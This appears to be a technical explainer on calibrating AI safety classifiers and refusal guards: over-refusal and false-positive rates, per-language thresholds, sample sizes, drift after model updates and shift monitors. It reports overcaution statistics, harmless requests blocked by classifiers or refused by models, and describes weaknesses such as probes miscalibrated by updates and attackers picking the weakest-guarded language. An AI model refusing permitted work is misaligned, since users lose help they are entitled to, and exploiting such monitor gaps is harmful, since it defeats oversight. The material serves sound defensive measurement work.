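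The cybersecurity safeguards followed in September with the release of Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

The announcement also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. Both descriptions can be accurate only if correct interventions also fell by about 60%, or were already very rare. The description of the 85% figure for biology changed too. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither percentage gives the current rate, since a fall of 85% could be from 4% of sessions to 0.6%, or from 0.4% to 0.06%.

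Reported false-positive rates also depend on how the operator defines a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a toxicologist's harmless question that goes to a weaker model is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to redirect such questions. An operator can therefore lower its false-positive rate by declaring more blocks intentional, even if users notice no difference. The system card reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

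Anthropic offers looser safeguards to professionals who pass its checks, which makes its flag rates harder to interpret. If the scientists and security researchers who trigger the most flags move to a separate service, the flag rate on the main service will fall even if the classifier hasn't changed.

### Refusals by the model itself

Anthropic's system cards also report on harmless requests that the models themselves refuse. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, very rarely refused harmless prompts related to Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It ranks Opus 5 among its recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. It also reports that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics.

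These results don't show how often users of Fable 5 had harmless requests blocked. In June, a biology teacher could have been using a model that almost never refused harmless questions, while the classifiers around it blocked nearly everything the teacher asked. To measure what users experience, an evaluator has to send the same harmless requests through the whole system and count both the classifiers' blocks and the model's refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry queries and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, for a total of 7%.

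## Setting and resetting thresholds for each language or kind of traffic

If a detector ranks cases well in a slice but its threshold is in the wrong place, the developer can correct the threshold for that slice without retraining. The developer needs only harmless cases to restore the false-positive rate.

1. Divide the traffic into slices that the system can recognise automatically, such as languages, length ranges or code.
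2. Collect harmless cases from each slice and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Run the detector on the rest and sort their scores.
4. Set the threshold at the score that only the target share of these cases reaches.
5. Apply the threshold to the cases set aside and count how many it flags.

For a refusal judge, the equivalent of a harmless case is a reply that people have labelled as an answer.

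The cases used to set a threshold should come from the traffic the detector will handle. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* set thresholds for a tweet classifier on a benchmark's official development data, aiming for 90% reliability in each language. On the official test data, reliability in Moroccan Arabic was only 79.8%. When the researchers mixed the two sets and split them at random, reliability returned to 90%.

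Some slices may not need their own threshold. A developer can check by first applying the shared threshold to each sample. If the threshold is meant to flag 1% of harmless cases, it should flag about three in a sample of 299. If its true rate on that slice is 1%, it would flag seven or more only about 3% of the time.

### How many harmless cases are enough

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the sample will flag more than 1% of new cases about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each to flag at most 5% of the negative cases. About half of these thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above 5%. Yao and colleagues' fitted thresholds missed their error target about as often.

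A developer who wants more certainty has to set the threshold higher. The most cautious choice is just above the highest score in the sample. Let α be the target rate, and let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases in the slice exceed. The developer's threshold is too low only if all n sampled cases score below t*. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, the chance of missing the target is

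(1 − α)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

A 1% target requires a sample of at least 299 cases, and a 0.1% target requires at least 2,995. With fewer cases, even the highest score in the sample is not a safe enough threshold.

Measuring a false-positive rate precisely takes many more cases than keeping it under a limit. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) approximates the number of cases needed for a precise measurement as n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where p is the rate and r is the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of p.

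| Target false-positive rate | Cases needed to stay under it with 95% confidence | Cases needed to measure it to within 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 640 |
| 1% | 299 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 64,000 |

The minimum sample also makes the threshold higher than it needs to be. A threshold just above the highest of 299 scores flags only about 0.33% of harmless cases on average, a third of the 1% the developer was willing to accept, so the detector misses more harmful cases than necessary. With a larger sample, the developer can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score and keep the same 95% confidence. The last column of this table shows the share of harmful prompts missed at the average rate, based on the English bell curves used earlier, where a threshold at exactly 1% missed 25%.

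| Harmless cases in the sample | Threshold just above | Average false-positive rate | Miss rate at that false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | the highest score | 0.33% | 39% |
| 1,000 | the 5th highest | 0.50% | 34% |
| 5,000 | the 39th highest | 0.78% | 28% |
| 10,000 | the 84th highest | 0.84% | 27% |

These numbers apply to independent cases, which can be hard to find. One of Gao's tests of agent monitors had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% target, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Gao did not count a monitor that never raises an alarm as a success, even though its false-positive rate is zero.

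The 95% confidence also applies to only one slice at a time. A developer who sets thresholds for 50 languages this way should expect up to two or three of them to exceed the target. To be 95% confident that all 50 meet it, the developer could allow each language a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, which raises the minimum for a 1% target from 299 to 688 cases per language.

### The cost in a rare language

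On a service with a million messages a day, a language that makes up 0.01% of traffic supplies 100 a day. Collecting 299 takes three days, and collecting 2,995 takes a month. If only one message in a million is in the language, the smaller sample takes ten months and the larger one more than eight years. Most of the messages might also come from a few people, in which case they would not be independent.

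Someone who reads the language must also check that the messages are harmless. If reviewers mistake harmful messages for harmless ones, the threshold will be too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that such labelling errors have this effect on this kind of threshold, and offers a correction. Checking can be quick if harmful messages are rare, because the threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. A reviewer can start with the highest-scoring message and work down until they have found enough harmless ones. In the test sample, the reviewer needs to read only the messages that the detector flags.

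*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* concludes that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough when classifiers are allowed to assign a wrong label to up to 10% of texts. The reliability of the fitted thresholds varied from sample to sample by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation) with 100 labels and by about 2 with 200. That much variation is tolerable for a 10% target but not for a 1% target.

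The separate thresholds were worth having. With one threshold for all languages, the news classifier was right about 79.5% of the Somali articles it labelled by itself. A threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of articles passed to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

### Borrowing from other languages

Partial pooling is a compromise between sharing one threshold across languages and setting a separate one for each. The developer combines the few cases available in a language with what they know about other languages, and relies more on the language's own cases as they accumulate. None of these studies tried it on a refusal detector, but the bell curves give some idea of how much it could help.

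Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of s within each language, and the languages' mean scores have a standard deviation of d around their overall average. With n cases from a new language, the estimate of its mean is

w × (mean of the n cases) + (1 − w) × (average over all languages), where w = n / (n + s²/d²).

If s is 1 and d is 0.7, the language's own cases get 71% of the weight when there are five of them and 96% when there are 50. The developer then sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the estimated mean, as in English. With 50 cases, the estimate is typically off by about 0.14, which would put the false-positive rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%. Without correction, a language whose scores were all 0.7 higher than in English would have a false-positive rate of 5.2%.

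This works with so few cases because a mean is much easier to estimate than the top 1% of a distribution. But the method assumes that scores are equally spread out in every language. If they were more spread out in the new language, the false-positive rate would be too high even with a perfect estimate of the mean. Partial pooling also lacks the 95% guarantee, so the developer should replace the pooled threshold once enough cases are available.

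### When the underlying model changes

A well-placed threshold can become wrong when a developer updates the model that a probe monitors. Shire and Kim trained probes on 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates to public models, two of them on two sets of prompts each, for 18 tests in total.

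The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any cell. The table shows six of the updates. Its multiples are averages over many random splits of the prompts, so the first multiple is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

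| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one late training step | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
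| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

Recall rose wherever the false-positive rate doubled, so a developer who checked only harmful prompts would have thought the probe had improved. After the last update in the table, the probe flagged hardly any harmless prompts but caught only half as many harmful ones as before.

Eight of the ten large increases were in the first nine cells, where an instruction-trained model usually replaced a base model. The other nine mostly covered smaller updates from one instruction-trained model to another. Shire and Kim caution against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because they also formatted prompts differently in the two groups.

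To explain the changes, they used a two-moment model, which describes harmless scores by only their mean and standard deviation. If these were m₀ and s₀ before the update and m₁ and s₁ after it, the model moves each old score x to

m₁ + (x − m₀) × s₁ / s₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. The spread matters as well as the mean. In the English bell-curve example, raising the mean by 0.7 and the standard deviation to 1.3 together increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 10.5%, more than the two changes would add separately.

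Many of the 63 cases in which the two-moment model did well were easy because the rate had barely changed. In 22 cases, the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The two-moment model came within that factor of the true change in 17 of them, and a version that used only the mean did so in nine. The calculation can explain a change but can't forecast one, because it needs scores from the updated model.

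A developer can use the same idea to check an update before releasing it. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate the false-positive rate. Across 156 combinations of updates and model layers, this estimate detected 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. Counting the stored prompts that reached the old threshold worked about equally well. A check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

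To repair the detector in the nine cells of the first group, Shire and Kim set a new threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, using the scores that 1,000 stored harmless prompts received after the update. The false-positive rate on other prompts was then 0.98 to 1.02 times the target, or 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold did not preserve the higher recall that some updates had brought. In the worst case, recall fell from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the original 39.6%. A contaminated reference set can disable the detector, so developers need to protect the stored prompts.

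Resetting the threshold changes what a given score means, which is awkward if several systems use the score. Berlin proposes converting each new detector's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Fitting the conversion requires only harmless cases. In a test on credit-card fraud, the false-positive rates on new transactions were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. A developer could fit a separate conversion for each language so that operators could use one threshold for all of them. The developer would have to refit the conversions after every update, since an update may shift scores by different amounts in different languages.

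### Noticing that scores have drifted

A developer knows when a model update happens, but traffic can change without notice. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a guard's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of scores at or below x in each sample. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

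D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The monitor raises an alarm if D exceeds a limit. It needs no labels, because it checks only whether the scores have changed.

Leong fed four guards 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. In 694 of 800 trials (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every trial, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise an alarm, but 94 with Llama Guard's scores on Singlish prompts.

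These results provide little evidence of whether the monitor would detect a misplaced threshold. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the scores would have changed even if the guard had been working perfectly. An alarm is a reason to examine a labelled sample, which is the only way to tell whether the threshold needs to move.

False alarms were much more common on varied traffic. Leong assembled harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, to imitate real traffic. One guard's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong used the mixed traffic to reset the monitor's threshold. Before this test, Leong had removed prompts that the guard scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If most of the removed creative-writing prompts were harmless, creative writing needs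 its own threshold more urgently than many languages do.

A monitor that covers all traffic can also miss changes in a small slice. If a language accounts for 1% of messages, a complete change in its scores can move D by at most 0.01. The alarm limit in one of Leong's tests was 0.187, and the monitor reliably detected a change only when it affected at least 20% of prompts. In a simulation, methods that add up small deviations over time detected changes affecting as little as 4%, after more than 900 prompts. On mixed traffic, one of these methods raised constant false alarms in one run and few in another. Monitoring each slice separately avoids this problem, though a rare language will take longer to fill the window.

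Leong also tried to adapt the guards automatically after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method assigns each prompt a set of possible labels, which may contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and sends the prompt to a person unless the set contains exactly one. The developer sets the method up on labelled cases so that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. That guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. In theory, the developer can restore it by giving each old case x the weight

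w(x) = (probability of x in new traffic) / (probability of x in old traffic),

so that old cases resembling the new traffic count for more.

The adaptation had almost no effect on three of the four guards. Leong estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones using the guard's internal representations, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt. With so many numbers, it separated the two groups perfectly and gave every old prompt the same minimum weight. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the correct label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the adaptation raised it only to 19%.

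Reducing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share for Llama Guard from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of jailbreaks. But Leong didn't measure how many prompts the adapted system would send to a person, and that number may be high. Setting a new threshold on a checked sample is slower but more dependable.

### Which error should be equal?

The procedure so far gives every slice the same false-positive rate. A developer could instead give every slice the same miss rate, or choose each threshold to minimise the total harm from false positives and misses. These aims are compatible only if the detector separates harmful and harmless cases equally well in every slice.

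Consider again the language in which harmful prompts score only 1.5 on average, compared with 3 in English. Suppose each language has 100 harmful exchanges per million, and the developer considers a miss 3,000 times as costly as a false positive. The cheapest threshold is the point where a small move in either direction would add as much cost from one kind of error as it saved from the other. For these bell curves it is

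t = d/2 + ln(k)/d,

where d is the gap between the two means and k is 999,900 / (100 × 3,000), or 3.33. The table expresses the total cost as a number of false positives.

| Language and aim | Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, least total cost | 1.90 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 69,000 |
| Other language, same false-positive rate as English | 1.90 | 2.9% | 65.6% | 225,000 |
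| Other language, same miss rate as English | 0.40 | 34.4% | 13.6% | 385,000 |
| Other language, least total cost | 1.55 | 6.0% | 52.1% | 217,000 |

Equal false-positive rates treat innocent users alike, but the guard then misses two thirds of harmful requests in the second language. Equal miss rates matter for security, because an attacker can choose the language with the weakest protection, but they would require blocking a third of harmless messages from people who speak the second language. Minimising a weighted total of both errors leaves those speakers worse off than English speakers on both measures, and the result depends on how heavily somebody chooses to weight a missed harmful request against a blocked harmless one. Only a better detector, or perhaps translation into English, would remove the conflict between these goals.

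The aims also require different data. To be 95% confident that the miss rate in a language is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 independent harmful prompts, with the threshold set just below their lowest score. Harmful prompts are scarce in many languages, and a sample written by testers may not resemble real attacks.

For a guard that blocks messages by itself, the most practical starting point is to limit the false-positive rate in each slice, because the developer can check this with harmless traffic. The developer should still estimate the miss rate in each slice and treat a high one as a reason to improve the detector. In a cascade, where a first-stage flag does not block a message by itself, it makes more sense to equalise miss rates at the first stage and accept more false positives in some languages.

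### Objections to separate thresholds

Many systems use a single threshold for simplicity. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which tests detectors of hidden statistical marks in AI-generated text, calculates both a global threshold and separate ones. It bases its main results on the global threshold because real deployments use a single shared detector.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* notes that language identification software is less accurate for languages with little data. Occasional mistakes do limited harm. Suppose a language needs a threshold of 3.03 because its scores are all 0.7 higher than in English, and the system mistakes 5% of messages in that language for English. The false-positive rate for its speakers would be about 1.2%, compared with 5.2% if the English threshold applied to everyone.

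Mistakenly labeling English messages as another language matters more when that language is rare. If a service receives 900,000 English messages and 100 in a rare language, and the software assigns 0.1% of the English messages to the rare language, the sample for that language will contain 900 English messages and at most 100 that are actually in it. A threshold set on this sample would mostly reflect English. The developer should have a speaker of the language check the sample, and might use a shared threshold unless the software is very confident of a message's language.

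Many messages mix languages, such as Hindi in Latin letters with English words, and short messages may fit several languages. No single-language threshold is clearly right for them. The developer can put mixed and uncertain messages in a separate slice and set its threshold in the usual way. That slice will be varied, so its average may hide large differences, but a sample of real mixed messages is a better basis for a threshold than English alone.

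The most serious objection is that people may try to get a more lenient threshold. Translating a whole request into the language that needs a higher threshold, 3.03, would gain them nothing, because harmful requests also score 0.7 higher in that language and the guard misses 25% of them, the same as in English. But if the system applied that threshold to harmful requests still written in English, the guard would miss 51% of them.

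The system should therefore choose the threshold based on the language of the text, not the user's language setting. For mixed messages, it can apply the lowest threshold among the languages present. This would raise the false-positive rate for people who mix languages innocently, to as much as 5.2% in this example, so a second-stage check would be better than an immediate block. A single threshold carries a similar risk.

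### Adjustable refusals inside the model

Developers can also build an adjustable threshold into the model's own refusals. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the model begins with the refusal marker if that marker's probability exceeds it. Lowering the threshold makes refusals more common without further training.

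When Jain and colleagues lowered a single threshold for all requests to 0.1, the model refused more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, but its refusals of harmless look-alikes rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. They also trained a version with a separate refusal marker for each of five categories, such as unsafe requests and questions with no definite answer. Lowering the threshold for only two categories raised refusals of questions with no definite answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, while refusals of harmless look-alikes hardly changed, from 11.6% to 11.9%. These thresholds were set by type of request, not by language, but setting a separate threshold for each language has the same advantage.

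The marker does not fully determine the reply. In about 5% of cases, as judged by a language model, the single-marker model produced the refusal marker and then answered, or produced the answer marker and then refused. Some of those replies contained a disclaimer followed by an answer.

The production systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in 2025 and 2026 put their adjustable thresholds in guards and probes instead. An operator can change or replace the guards and probes without retraining the main model, and can set a different threshold for each kind of traffic.
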